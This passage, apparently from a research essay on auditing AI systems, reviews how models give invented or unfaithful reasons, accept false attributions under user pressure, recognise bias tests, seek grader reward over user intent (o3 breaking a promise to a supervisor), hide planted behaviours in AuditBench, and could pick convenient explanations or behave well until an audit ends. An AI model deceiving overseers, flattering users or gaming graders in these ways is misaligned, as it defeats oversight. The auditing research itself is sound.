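About 32% of the specific complaints were wrong before any edit, because the profile contained the supposedly missing fact. An overseer can catch such errors just by reading the profile, though they may result from carelessness rather than concealment.

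In a pilot with three models and 40 questions, the models rejected a candidate for lacking something in 20.8% of items when not asked to, and in 72.5% when asked. Their accuracy was about 68% either way. The models may therefore pick a rival and find fault with it only when asked, although the rejected candidates' higher starting probability suggests that the models did not choose rivals at random.

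### Reasons that people invent

Psychologists have long known that people give reasons that cannot have caused their choices. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study in which 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was of the best quality. They preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. When asked whether position might have had an effect, nearly everyone denied it.

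The stockings make a good contrast because they differed only in position. A shopper who praised the fabric of her chosen pair cited a feature that the other pairs shared, so under Lipton's difference condition the fabric could not explain why she chose that pair rather than another.

Nisbett and Wilson looked for situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so their results do not show how often people are wrong in general. They add that they were no better at predicting what would influence participants than the participants were at reporting it. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that people who cite the stockings as proof that introspection is untrustworthy misunderstand what introspection is supposed to reveal. The position effect, at least, was visible only in the totals, which no individual shopper could see.

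Language models' stated reasons only partly match the factors that influence their choices. *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026) compares the reasons models gave for recommending hotels with the attribute weights implied by their choices. The two rankings of attributes broadly agreed, with correlations between 0.59 and 0.85. But a hotel's position in the list accounted for 4.1% of the influence on the choices and appeared in at most 0.7% of the reasons. One model mentioned brand in up to 55% of its reasons, though brand accounted for only 2.0% of the influence. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026), which covers choices about drugs, policy and software, the attribute a model named as its reason matched the one inferred from its choices 61.0% of the time.

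An auditor could therefore learn something from the reasons the assistant usually gives. But if the supplier's name affects its choices the way list position does, the name might influence many recommendations while almost never appearing in the explanations.

Lists of reasons and totals do not show which particular explanations are invented. Johansson, Hall and colleagues found a way to identify individual cases in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005). They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. In some trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had not chosen, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Even counting those who said afterwards that they had noticed something, the total was at most 26%.

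The researchers compared explanations of swapped and genuine choices, and found no difference in confidence, detail or emotion. Some people cited features that only the substituted face had, so they must have invented those reasons after the swap. Others also missed the swap but still said something true about the face they had originally chosen, for instance by praising a smile when the woman in the substituted photograph looked solemn.

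Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, repeated the experiment with people who rate AI responses, a task companies hire people to do when training models. Each of 50 annotators compared 20 pairs of responses. After four of the comparisons, the page asking them to justify their choice showed the response they had rejected as the one they had selected. The annotators missed 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of them missed all four.

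Some annotators who missed a swap still gave reasons that fit their original choice. The justification described the response the annotator had originally chosen in 34.5% of the swapped trials, clearly described the substituted text in 21%, and was too vague to match to either in 35.5%. Language models sorted the justifications, with some manual checks, so these proportions are less certain than the number of missed swaps. They suggest that a fluent explanation after a false prompt can still partly reflect the real choice.

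### Attributing the wrong choice to a model

If the assistant recommended B and the auditor asks "Why A rather than B?", the assistant should correct her. Wu tested whether fifteen language models would do this. Each model chose between two responses and explained its choice. Wu then sent a calm message congratulating the model on preferring the other response and asking for more detail.

Nine models went along with the false attribution in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six did so in 4.1% to 33%. In one pilot trial, DeepSeek-V3 first called a response vague and repetitive, then praised the same response as focused and clear after the false attribution.

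The models could still see their first answer, so they could detect the error by rereading it. Wu therefore ran another version in which the first answer contained only the letter of the chosen response. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance of false attributions rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Three other models also accepted significantly more of them, while six still detected nearly all of them. Wu concludes that some models had been comparing the question with their earlier wording rather than monitoring their preferences. However, the letter was still visible, so a model that accepted a false attribution may have failed to use the letter, or may have favored agreeing with the user over correcting them.

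Social pressure had a larger effect. In another condition, the user described the model's choice correctly but said that the other response was much better and asked it to reconsider. Across thirteen models, the median acceptance rate was 91.4%. Wu left out two models because a coding error had mixed pressure with false attribution. A model that gives in may be treating the user's opinion as a reason to change its mind rather than forgetting its choice. Even so, a question that hints at which answer the user prefers can change the choice it asks about.

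These models are no longer the strongest available. Wu tested them on pairs of responses with no clear right answer, and they accepted false attributions more often when their first preference was weak. An audit for a mild bias would face the same problem, because the offers that reveal such a bias are close in quality.

An experiment in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer to the face swap, because rereading the text is not enough to detect the substitution. The researchers forced Anthropic's Claude models to answer with a random word, then asked whether they had meant to say it. The models usually said it was an accident. The researchers then added a pattern associated with that word to the models' internal states while the models read the text before the forced answer. Claude Opus 4.1 became more likely to say that it had meant the word, and it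 invented an explanation of why the word had come to mind. Adding the pattern after the forced answer had no such effect.

So the model's judgement of whether it had intended the word depended partly on its earlier internal state, not only on the visible text. But its explanation was false, because the word was represented in that state only as a result of the researchers' intervention. A model may have some access to what it was about to say but not to the cause.

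### Secret choices

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, examines cases where, unlike in Wu's experiments, the model may not have made a choice before being asked about it. Shkolnikov showed two recent models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly and reply only with "DONE". After some yes-or-no questions, Shkolnikov asked which option the model had chosen.

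The models' answers were spread across the ten options. The models cannot have been reporting a choice specific to each game, because the text before the final question was the same every time. A language model computes its internal state from the preceding text, so its state was also the same, and its answers differed only because it sampled its replies. A model could still favour one option in every game, but the spread of answers gives no sign of a strong preference.

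To show that the models could keep a secret choice if they had one, Shkolnikov wrote one into their instructions: "Your secret choice for this game is index 8." When asked later, the models gave that option about 99.9% of the probability. In a separate test that asked for the number listed under the option, they were right in all 160 cases. When the models had first named an option at random and could see it in the conversation, about 99% of their later answers matched it.

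The models explained why they had chosen an option even when it had come from random sampling. In a control, Shkolnikov supplied the secret choice and stated that the model had chosen it because it was even-numbered. When asked to explain the choice, the models gave that reason.

The control shows that a later explanation can include a reason that existed beforehand. But here the reason was a sentence in the instructions, which the model could reread. If a vendor had secretly given the assistant a written instruction to favour S, the assistant could likewise report it, unless it had been told or trained not to. If the assistant had instead learned the preference from old purchase records, it would have no such sentence to reread. The models that Plunkett and colleagues trained could describe learned preferences to some extent, but less accurately.

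An auditor who asks why the assistant rejected B faces a mixture of these cases. The conversation shows that the assistant recommended A. But it may not have compared A with B in particular, or found fault with B's delivery terms, until the auditor asked.

### Reasoning written after the decision

Even when an assistant writes its reasoning before its recommendation, the model can have settled on an answer already and then write reasoning to support it. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for such cases in five models with up to 9 billion parameters. The models wrote out their reasoning and then answered four kinds of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a statement about sport was plausible.

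The researchers recorded each model's internal state just before it began its reasoning. They averaged the states that led to "yes" and those that led to "no", and subtracted one average from the other:

w = μ<sub>yes</sub> − μ<sub>no</sub>

They then measured how closely each new state pointed in the direction w and used this to predict the answer. On their measure of accuracy, 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation of the two answers. For anachronisms and social judgements, every model scored at least 0.98. For logical deduction, where writing out the reasoning helped the models most, the scores were between 0.69 and 0.88. So on some tasks the answer was largely predictable before the model wrote any reasoning, while on others the reasoning seems to have influenced the answer more.

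To test whether the direction also influenced the answer, Cox and colleagues added multiples of w to the model's states as it generated text. This often reversed the answer, and more often than random changes of the same size did. In one example, the altered model's reasoning for its new answer included the false claim that the footballer Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In other cases, the premises were correct but the conclusion did not follow from them.

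The false claims look as if they were invented to defend an answer. However, the researchers altered the model's states throughout the reasoning, so they may also have distorted its beliefs about the premises. Models also sometimes abandoned an answer they had leaned towards early on. When the researchers replaced the reasoning with a version containing a mistake, every model reversed more than half of its correct answers about anachronisms.

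Asking a model for its reasons before it decides can also change the decision. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026), an experiment on attitudes to affordable housing, found that asking for a rationale first changed between a fifth and more than a third of models' main choices. An auditor who asks first could therefore be examining different recommendations from the ones buyers receive. Asking afterwards leaves the recommendation unchanged but lets the assistant rationalise it.

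A model with good judgement is also no more likely to give a frank explanation. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) reports a study in which six leading models judged the ages of writers, learned the truth and explained their reasoning. DeepSeek V4 mentioned stereotypes in 68 of 114 sessions, by far the highest rate. In separate sessions, it was the least accurate and most confident of the six.

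### Why passing the test does not identify the cause

Suppose the purchasing assistant in the worked example also gives 2 points to any offer with a delivery guarantee, and neither A nor B has one. A scores 11, including the undisclosed bonus of 3 for supplier S, and B scores 10. The assistant says it rejected B because B has no guarantee. When the auditor adds one to B's offer, B's score rises to 12 and the assistant switches to B. Adding an irrelevant sentence instead does not change the choice. The stated reason passes the test and its control, but it does not explain why the assistant originally chose A, because A had no guarantee either. Without the bonus, A would have scored 8 and the assistant would have chosen B.

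The test can also reject a reason that did count. If A had come with a guarantee, it would have scored 13, and the lack of one would have been a disadvantage for B. Adding a guarantee to B's offer would raise its score only to 12, so B would still lose. The auditor might then conclude that the missing guarantee hadn't counted against B, when it had counted but wasn't decisive.

She can reduce the first error by checking whether the chosen offer has the same fault. The second error can help her, because if the assistant presents the missing guarantee as its only objection to B and still picks A after she adds one, she knows that its explanation was incomplete. She can then ask for its next objection and remove that too. If the assistant still recommends A once B is at least as good in every respect it has mentioned, that suggests an undisclosed factor is affecting its choice.

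A successful repair shows that the assistant is sensitive to the fact it named, at least for the offers tested. It does not show that this fact caused the original choice, because the second run is a new decision on a different input and does not reveal what happened in the first. Rastogi therefore leaves open whether the models' stated reasons caused their original choices. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) likewise treats the observable influence of an inserted word as a proxy for an internal cause that researchers cannot see directly.

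Access to the assistant's internal states could narrow the gap, but it is not obvious what to measure. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that an explanation can name the true cause even if that cause played no part in producing the explanation. For example, the assistant might correctly say that it chose A for its price, but say so only because "price" is a common answer to such questions. The explanation would pass a test of whether price had mattered, but the auditor would have no reason to expect a correct explanation when the cause is less conventional, such as a preference for one supplier. The paper proposes that researchers vary a cause they already know and check whether it affects the computation that produces the explanation, whether or not the explanation mentions it.

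## Audits in which the overseer chooses the comparison

An auditor can also test the purchasing assistant with matched pairs, without asking for its reasons. Social scientists have long studied discrimination this way, because an employer who favours some applicants is unlikely to say so and may not be aware of it.

### Matched pairs in hiring

Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, sent fictitious résumés to employers who had advertised in Boston and Chicago newspapers. Each résumé had either a white-sounding or an African-American-sounding name. Résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks. According to an NBER summary, *Employers' Replies to Racial Names*, applicants with white names needed to send about 10 résumés to get one callback, while those with African-American names needed to send around 15.

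The design builds Lipton's difference condition into the comparison. Education and experience are the same on average for both groups of names, so they cannot explain why one group did better.

One pair of applications reveals little about a particular employer, because the employer may call only one of two equal applicants by chance. For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Kline, Rose and Walters sent more than 83,000 applications to 108 large companies, with four pairs of applications for each of up to 125 jobs per company. About 24% of all applications received a reply, and distinctively Black names reduced the chance of one by 2.1 percentage points. Because the researchers tested each company many times, they could also identify 23 companies that discriminated against Black applicants. They expected at most 5% of the companies identified to be errors.

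Kline and colleagues set out to measure unequal treatment "however motivated". An employer that dislikes Black applicants and one that believes, rightly or wrongly, that a name predicts productivity can produce the same gap in treatment. Similarly, an auditor who finds a gap by swapping supplier names can't tell from the gap alone what motivated it.

The economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman raised another objection. Suppose an employer expects two applicants with identical résumés to be equally able on average, but is less certain about one of them. That applicant is more likely than the other to be good enough if the résumés fall slightly short of what the job requires, and less likely if they comfortably exceed it. The gap could therefore favor either applicant, depending on the quality of the résumés the researchers wrote. An auditor of the purchasing assistant can check for this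 effect by repeating her comparison with weak, average and strong offers.

### Paired prompts for language models

Language models are easier to audit than employers because a researcher can give them the same case thousands of times. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) adapted the method for 14 models. Each model read a real job advertisement and one applicant's profile, then answered "yes" or "no" when asked whether the applicant should get a telephone interview. The researchers used 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed only in the applicant's name.

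Pairs in which both applicants get the same answer contribute nothing to the gap. With OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, only the white applicant succeeded in 953 pairs and only the Black applicant in 443. The gap was therefore

(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 0.0212

or 2.12 percentage points. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and four showed no significant gap. Even for GPT-3.5-turbo, the name changed the answer in only about one pair in 17, so an auditor who tried a dozen pairs would have had roughly an even chance of seeing no difference at all.

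Gao and colleagues decided in advance to test race and gender. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) automates the choice of what to vary. A language model reads 30 applications, without seeing any decisions, and proposes attributes that might matter. For each attribute, the program writes two versions of an application, one that makes the attribute prominent and one that removes it. It then counts how often the tested model's decision changes between the two, in each direction. If the tested model cites the attribute as a reason in more than 30% of the cases where its decision changed, the program does not count the attribute as hidden.

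Across seven models and three tasks (hiring, loans and university admissions), most of the hidden effects were between 2 and 6 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, approved loans 3.7 points more often for applicants who mentioned a minority religion than for those who mentioned a majority one. In one pair with identical finances, it called the debts a decisive problem in one version and wrote that creditworthiness outweighed them in the other. The method also found an effect that earlier studies of the same hiring data had not tested. QwQ-32B favoured applicants who spoke Spanish, although the job advertisement did not mention languages.

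To check the method, Arcuschin and colleagues secretly instructed Gemma 3 27B to favour or disfavour particular attributes. The program detected 34 of these 40 biases and got the direction right every time. But it can only find effects of attributes that the first model proposes, and an edit may change more than intended. A quality check removed 42% of the proposed attributes because their edits were not clean enough.

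### When the model recognises the test

A matched pair can be uninformative if it is obviously a test. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) asked five current models to rank four applications that were identical except for names signalling race. The models were allowed to give ties, and they tied all four applications every time. They did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. When asked in an open question what such a request was for, they described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. The requests always combined identical content with a recognisable test, so the researchers could not tell which of the two produced the ties.

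They therefore also disguised the comparison by varying the quality of the four applications in each set. Across many sets, each racial group appeared equally often at each quality level and in each position. The models' output then identified the request as a bias test, unprompted, only 2% of the time. An auditor could hide her comparison of supplier S with its rivals in the same way, by spreading it over many ordinary-looking sets of offers.

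None of the 36 differences that Vohra and Ravikiran had planned to test across hiring, lending and medical triage was significant after correction. To check how sensitive the audit was, they added artificial disparities to the triage rankings. They measured a disparity of 0.50 as 0.48, but could not reliably distinguish disparities of 0.05 and 0.10 from zero, so the audit could have missed a mild bias. The advantage a candidate gained from being listed first was about twice as large as the largest demographic effect on the rankings, though the difference between the two was uncertain.

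One of the researchers' checks at first appeared to show a racial gap of 0.32 points on a five-point scale. In that subsample, Black names had ended up on weaker applications. When the researchers compared names on the same applications, the gap shrank to 0.01.

### Measuring a preference in money

An auditor can also vary many things at once if she does so at random. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) used this method to test AI shopping agents, which are similar to the purchasing assistant. The agents chose one of eight products on a simulated shop page. The researchers ran 500 scenarios for each of eight product categories, randomly changing the products' positions, prices, ratings and numbers of reviews, and adding badges such as "Sponsored" and "Overall Pick".

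They then estimated how much each feature added to a product's appeal. Because price was among the features, they could express the others as price increases. If a badge adds β<sub>badge</sub> to a product's appeal, and each unit of the logarithm of price subtracts β<sub>price</sub>, the badge makes up for multiplying the price by

k = exp(β<sub>badge</sub> / β<sub>price</sub>)

For Claude Sonnet 4, the "Overall Pick" badge had a weight of 1.060 and price a weight of 1.623, so a product with the badge could cost 92% more and remain equally attractive. The figure was 65% for GPT-4.1 and 138% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The "Sponsored" label reduced a 10% chance of selection to between 7.9% and 8.9%.

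With randomised supplier names, the same calculation would estimate the price equivalent of the assistant's preference for S without using its explanations. The estimate would apply only to the version tested. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model switched from favouring products in the bottom row to favouring those in the top row.

### Changing what a model believes

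When a model's grader rewards what its developers intend, varying the offers cannot show whether the model follows the developers' intentions or the grader. Højmark and colleagues call following the grader reward-seeking, and they measured it by changing models' beliefs about who wants what.

A prompt is sometimes enough to expose a hidden objective. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a user asks a version of OpenAI's o3 for a random odd number, while stray text in the prompt indicates that a grader rewards even ones. The model answers 4. But a model may disbelieve such text or suspect that it is being tested. GPT-5.5 recognised a similar conflict as a test and followed the user's request.

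The researchers therefore instilled the beliefs through training. They used a language model to write roughly 4,600 documents for each belief, including news articles, memos and academic papers. A document might describe a world in which OpenAI's grader gives higher scores to a certain style of code. None of the documents showed an AI system acting on this information, because the model under study might then have copied the behaviour.

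Teaching the model only what the grader wants gives an ambiguous result. Suppose the model learns that the grader likes list comprehensions, a compact way to build lists in Python code, and starts to write more of them. It may be doing so to please the grader, or because it has inferred that users like them too. In early experiments by Højmark and colleagues, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership made this kind of inference. It read that European law required comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must support the law, and used them.

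To prevent this, the researchers taught each model two opposing preferences. They then trained a second copy with the preferences reversed, so that the two objectives call for different code in each copy:

| What the copy learned | Code if it follows the grader | Code if it follows users |
|---|---|---|
| Grader wants comprehensions, users want loops | Comprehensions | Loops |
| Grader wants loops, users want comprehensions | Loops | Comprehensions |

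The measure of reward-seeking is the difference between the copies:

Gap = R(G<sub>f</sub>, D<sub>¬f</sub>) − R(G<sub>¬f</sub>, D<sub>f</sub>)

R is the proportion of programs with feature f, here comprehensions. G<sub>f</sub> means the grader wants the feature, and D<sub>¬f</sub> means the opposing party wants the alternative. A model that always followed the grader would have a gap of 100 percentage points, and one that always followed users would have a gap of −100. A model that wrote comprehensions by default would write them in both copies and have a gap of zero. For most results, the researchers converted the rates to log-odds, because a rate close to 0% or 100% has little room to move.

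They first tried the method on three models they had trained, one each to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified whom each model was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to that model being weakly trained and having started out leaning towards the grader. They also tested a model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained in a way that led it to cheat on coding tests. Its average gap in favour of the grader was 86 points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training.

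The main experiment used four checkpoints (saved versions) from a capabilities-focused training run of o3 that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in favour of the grader grew as training went on, whether the opposing party was users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. The gap changed comparatively little when neither party was the grader, so the later checkpoints had not simply become more responsive to everyone's preferences.

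A second experiment was about honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed for its task. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
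|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

If tested with only the second set of beliefs, the late checkpoint would have looked more honest than the early one. The contrast shows that its honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded. A test involving falsified reports showed a similar pattern.

All of this comes from a single training run. The gap compares only the two parties named in the documents, so a third party could influence the model more than either. A gap of zero would be hard to interpret, since the model might have failed to recall the documents during the task. Højmark and colleagues found that recall was sometimes poor even when the model could answer direct questions about the documents.

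In a discussion of the paper, Højmark and colleagues suggest that the method might also detect secret loyalties, though they have hardly explored this. An auditor could train one copy of the purchasing assistant to believe that S has bought one rival, and another copy to believe that S has bought a different rival. If the assistant promotes S's business, each copy should shift its orders towards the rival it believes S has bought. The orders should not shift this way if the assistant merely associates the name S with punctual delivery. The training documents would have to make clear that the rival's service had not changed under its new owner, or an honest assistant might shift its orders too.

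### Searching for an unknown behaviour

Højmark and colleagues knew which objectives they wanted to separate, but the investigators in AuditBench have to work out what to look for. The 14 behaviours planted in the models include favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions and giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. Sheshadri and colleagues trained the models not to confess to these behaviours. The main tests used versions of Llama 3.3 70B.

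The investigator was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It examined a model until it had written 25,000 tokens, then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and succeeded if any was right. It did this 16 times for each model with each of 13 tool configurations. Every configuration let it hold ordinary conversations with the model, and all but one added another tool.

| Tools available | Success rate |
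|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with varied prompts from an auxiliary model | 58.0% |
| Generating the user's messages, with varied prompts from an auxiliary model | 53.2% |
| Supplying the start of the model's answer, with varied prompts from an auxiliary model | 51.6% |
| Any one of these three without the auxiliary model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues a piece of raw text instead of answering as an assistant. This tool helped only when an auxiliary model wrote many different prompts, partly because the investigator rarely used it well by itself. In two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the investigator never tried it. Honesty steering changes the model's internal states in a direction derived from honest and dishonest answers. The steered models often confessed to faults they did not have, which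 led the investigator to pursue false leads.

Results varied widely around the 58.0% average. Some models had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and others from example conversations. Text completion with varied prompts succeeded in more than 80% of runs on the models trained on documents. Continuing a text resembles how those models were trained, so the tool may have recovered the documents' content rather than revealed the models' preferences. On the hardest group of models, which had learned from conversations, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

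In one case, a tool led the investigator to a useful foil. Using ordinary chat, the investigator rarely discovered that the model flattered Anthropic's researchers. When an auxiliary tool had the model generate users' messages, some of the imaginary users said they worked at Anthropic. This gave the investigator a hypothesis, which it tested by comparing how the model treated people from different AI companies. It identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs with one version of the model and 14 of 16 with another.

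AuditBench therefore gives some support for trying many varied inputs instead of relying on direct questions. It does not measure how well contrastive why-questions work, because none of the 13 configurations consisted of asking them. The investigator could have asked "why A rather than B?" in ordinary chat, but the researchers did not require this or compare runs with and without such questions.

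### An experiment on contrastive questions

Researchers could test such questions on the same models. Behaviours that affect choices, such as favouring Russia, self-promotion, or opposing AI regulation, would suit the experiment best. Growing more excitable as a conversation goes on would be less suitable, since a model with that behaviour may never have to choose between options. AuditBench provides four differently trained models for each behaviour, so six suitable behaviours would give 24 models.

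In each run, the investigator would present a fixed number of choices without knowing which behaviour it was looking for. For instance, it might ask a model to advise a government on two pipeline routes, one through Russia and one that is cheaper and equally safe. If the model recommends the Russian route, the cheaper one is a good foil, because an adviser with no hidden loyalty would have chosen it. The experiment would compare six conditions:

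| Condition | Foil | What the investigator sees |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | None required | The conversation |
| Plain question | None | The choice and the answer to "why A?" |
| Random foil | A rejected option picked at random | The choice and the answer to "why A rather than B?" |
| Chosen foil | A rejected option picked by the investigator | The choice and the answer to "why A rather than B?" |
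| Choices only | Picked by the investigator | The choice, with no explanation |
| Borrowed answer | Picked by the investigator | The choice and another model's defence of it |

If chosen foils did better than random ones, the investigator's selection of the foil would matter. The comparison with the model's choices alone is more important, because a well-designed menu of options can expose a preference even if the model never explains itself. If explanations added nothing to the choices, an overseer could stop asking for them. The borrowed answers would come from the original Llama, defending the choice that the audited model had made. If they helped just as much as the audited model's own answers, those answers would contain no useful information about the audited model beyond what another model could invent.

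All conditions should allow the same number of choices, the same amount of text and ten guesses. The investigator should present each menu in both orders, mix in menus whose options differ only in something irrelevant, and hide the revealing comparisons among ordinary ones. The researchers should check beforehand that each planted behaviour changes the model's choices, since a failure to detect it would otherwise mean little.

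Two further controls would catch lucky guesses and false accusations. In the first, the investigator would make its ten guesses without talking to the model. In the second, it would audit the original Llama, which has no planted behaviour, and would be allowed to report finding nothing. Llama may have quirks of its own, which the researchers would need to know before counting an accusation as false.

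With 16 runs per model, each condition would have 384 runs. If the runs were independent and about 40% succeeded, the standard error of the difference between two conditions would be about 3.5 percentage points. Runs on the same model are likely to have similar results, so the real uncertainty would be greater, and the analysis should compare the conditions model by model.

Researchers could reproduce the purchasing case by training a second set of models on buying records that contain a bonus for one supplier, worth 0, 1 or 3 points of the declared score. Varying the bonus would show how small a preference each kind of question can detect. The models trained on records with no bonus would show how often the investigator wrongly suspects an assistant that has no favourite.

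## How the choice of foil can be manipulated

In the audits described so far, the overseer chose the foil. But when a buyer types only "Why A?", the purchasing assistant has to choose it, and when a vendor publishes an account of how its assistant ranks offers, the vendor chooses which offers to compare. An overseer's own foils can also cause problems, because they reveal what she suspects. Any of these choices can produce a misleading explanation that contains no false statement.

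### Convenient foils

When the buyer in the worked example asks why the assistant recommended A, the assistant can compare A with C, which is clearly worse, or with E, which also comes from S. In either case, it can truthfully reply that A is of better quality.

Checking whether this reply is true doesn't help the buyer. If she looks up the two offers, she will find that A is indeed better. With ten rejected offers, there are ten questions of the form "why A rather than this one?", each with a true answer, and her check covers only the question the assistant picked.

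How much this matters depends on what the explainer wants. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative from adversarial settings. A company that builds a tool for detecting skin cancer and the doctors who use it both want helpful explanations. A bank that has refused a loan does not share this interest with an applicant who wants to contest the refusal, so it has an incentive to give the explanation that is hardest to challenge.

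The bank would have many explanations to choose from. Bordt and colleagues applied four standard explanation methods to the same prediction by the same model. One method gave a large weight to the first of the 12 input features, while another gave the most weight to the ninth. They also found more than 100 counterfactual explanations for each person in a well-known German credit dataset with 20 features per applicant. A bank could give an applicant one that involves savings and leave out one that involves age. Bordt and colleagues argue that a complicated model has no unique true reason for a decision, so nobody can show that the bank chose the wrong explanation.

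Their experiments used models that classify rows in a table and separate programs that explain the classifications. An assistant that explains itself in words probably has even more freedom, since it can choose both which foil to discuss and what to say about it.

An explanation can mislead even when it is faithful by a standard definition. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) discusses classifiers in which one part selects words from a text and a second part classifies the text using only those words. Researchers have called the selected words a faithful explanation because the second part provably had access to nothing else. But the first part may already have determined the classification for another reason. In an invented film review, it could settle on a negative verdict because of the word "Iran" and then select only "disappointed",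 which looks like a sensible reason for that verdict. The second part did use "disappointed", but the explanation hides the influence of "Iran", just as a true statement that A is better than C can hide why the system chose A.

People may not object to true explanations of this kind. Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2019), in *(When) Can AI Bots Lie?*, asked 147 online participants about an imaginary rescue team in a damaged building. In one scenario, a team member explains a roundabout route with an accurate statement about the building's layout that played no part in choosing the route. When both teammates were human, 15% of participants opposed this and more than half approved. Approval was higher when a robot gave the explanation. But these participants were judging teammates with a shared goal, and an auditor looking for hidden objectives might be stricter.

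### Explainers with a model of the listener

An explainer can pick a convenient foil more reliably if it knows what the listener believes. Chakraborti and Kambhampati, in *(How) Can AI Bots Lie?*, analyse this possibility for planning programs similar to RADAR-X. To explain a plan π, such a program adds corrections E to the human's model of the task, M<sub>H</sub>, so that

C(π, M<sub>H</sub> + E) = C*(M<sub>H</sub> + E)

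The left side is the cost of the plan in the human's corrected model, and the right side is the lowest cost of any plan in that model. When the two are equal, the human can't think of a better foil, and the explanation has succeeded.

An honest program takes its corrections only from its own model, M<sub>R</sub>. The equation doesn't require this, so false corrections could also satisfy it, and they could justify a plan that is not the best one in the program's own model. In the paper's example, a robot has to photograph a swimming pool in a damaged building. It takes a detour because of rubble in two places that its supervisor's map doesn't show. It could explain the detour with two true statements about the rubble, or with one false statement that a door on the direct route is blocked.

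Another version of the story is closer to a hidden objective. The robot takes the direct route over the rubble, as its supervisor expects, and then sits by the pool, which was its real goal. The plan looks like the right one for taking the photograph, so the supervisor never asks why the robot chose it. The purchasing assistant's mild bias would go unquestioned for the same reason.

Chakraborti and Kambhampati state that somebody would have to program such deception deliberately. Omission is the exception, because a program that keeps its explanations short leaves the human's other false beliefs uncorrected if they don't affect the plan in question. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a book on explainable planning, says these omissions could be called lies, but it reserves the word for cases where the program gives information that is false according to its own model.

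This reassurance does not apply to language models, because nobody programs their answers line by line. If training rewards explanations that satisfy users, it rewards leaving the listener with no better foil in mind, which is roughly what the equation describes.

### What a foil reveals about the overseer

The auditor can name the foil herself, but the assistant can then learn from her question. If she asks "Why A rather than B?", she reveals that she has noticed B and probably thinks it is better. The assistant can then look for a weakness in B that she can't easily check, such as worse technical support. If she asks "Why S rather than an equally good supplier?", she reveals her suspicion that the assistant favours S. An assistant that recognises this suspicion could deny having a favourite and recommend S's rivals until the audit is over.

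RADAR-X shows how a system can fit its answer to the question without dishonesty. It selects corrections that refute the user's foil, but Valmeekam and colleagues designed it to take every correction from its own model of the task, so it can't invent facts. A language model has no comparable restriction and could refute the foil with invented facts.

The wording of the question can also change the model's choice. Most of the models in Wu's experiment abandoned their preference when a user said the other option was much better, so a foil phrased as a complaint may produce a new recommendation instead of the reasons for the original one.

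Other foils are loaded because they presuppose a comparison the model never made. Suppose the auditor asks, "Why A rather than a supplier with a better safety record?", although none of the offers mentioned safety. The assistant should correct the question. If it tries to be helpful instead, it might reply that A's lower price outweighed the safety concerns. The auditor could then conclude that the assistant sacrifices safety to save money, when it had never considered safety. A loaded foil can therefore lead to a false accusation as easily as to false reassurance. In Rastogi's pilot, models found fault with rejected candidates far more often when asked to, which suggests that the risk is real.

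The auditor therefore has to choose between hiding what she suspects and controlling the foil. A plain "Why A?" reveals little about her suspicion but lets the assistant pick the foil, while naming a precise foil prevents that but reveals more. She can reduce this problem by asking about every rejected offer, so that the one she cares about doesn't stand out.

### Reference cases and the baseline

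Many explanation methods compare a case with a whole set of others. SHAP, one of the most widely used, measures how a case differs from a reference population and divides the difference in the model's output among the input features. For a score that adds up weighted features, as the assistant's does, one common version of the method gives feature k the credit

c<sub>k</sub> = w<sub>k</sub>(x<sub>k</sub> − r<sub>k</sub>)

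where w<sub>k</sub> is the weight of the feature, x<sub>k</sub> is its value in the case being explained, and r<sub>k</sub> is its average value in the reference cases. The reference cases act as a collective foil.

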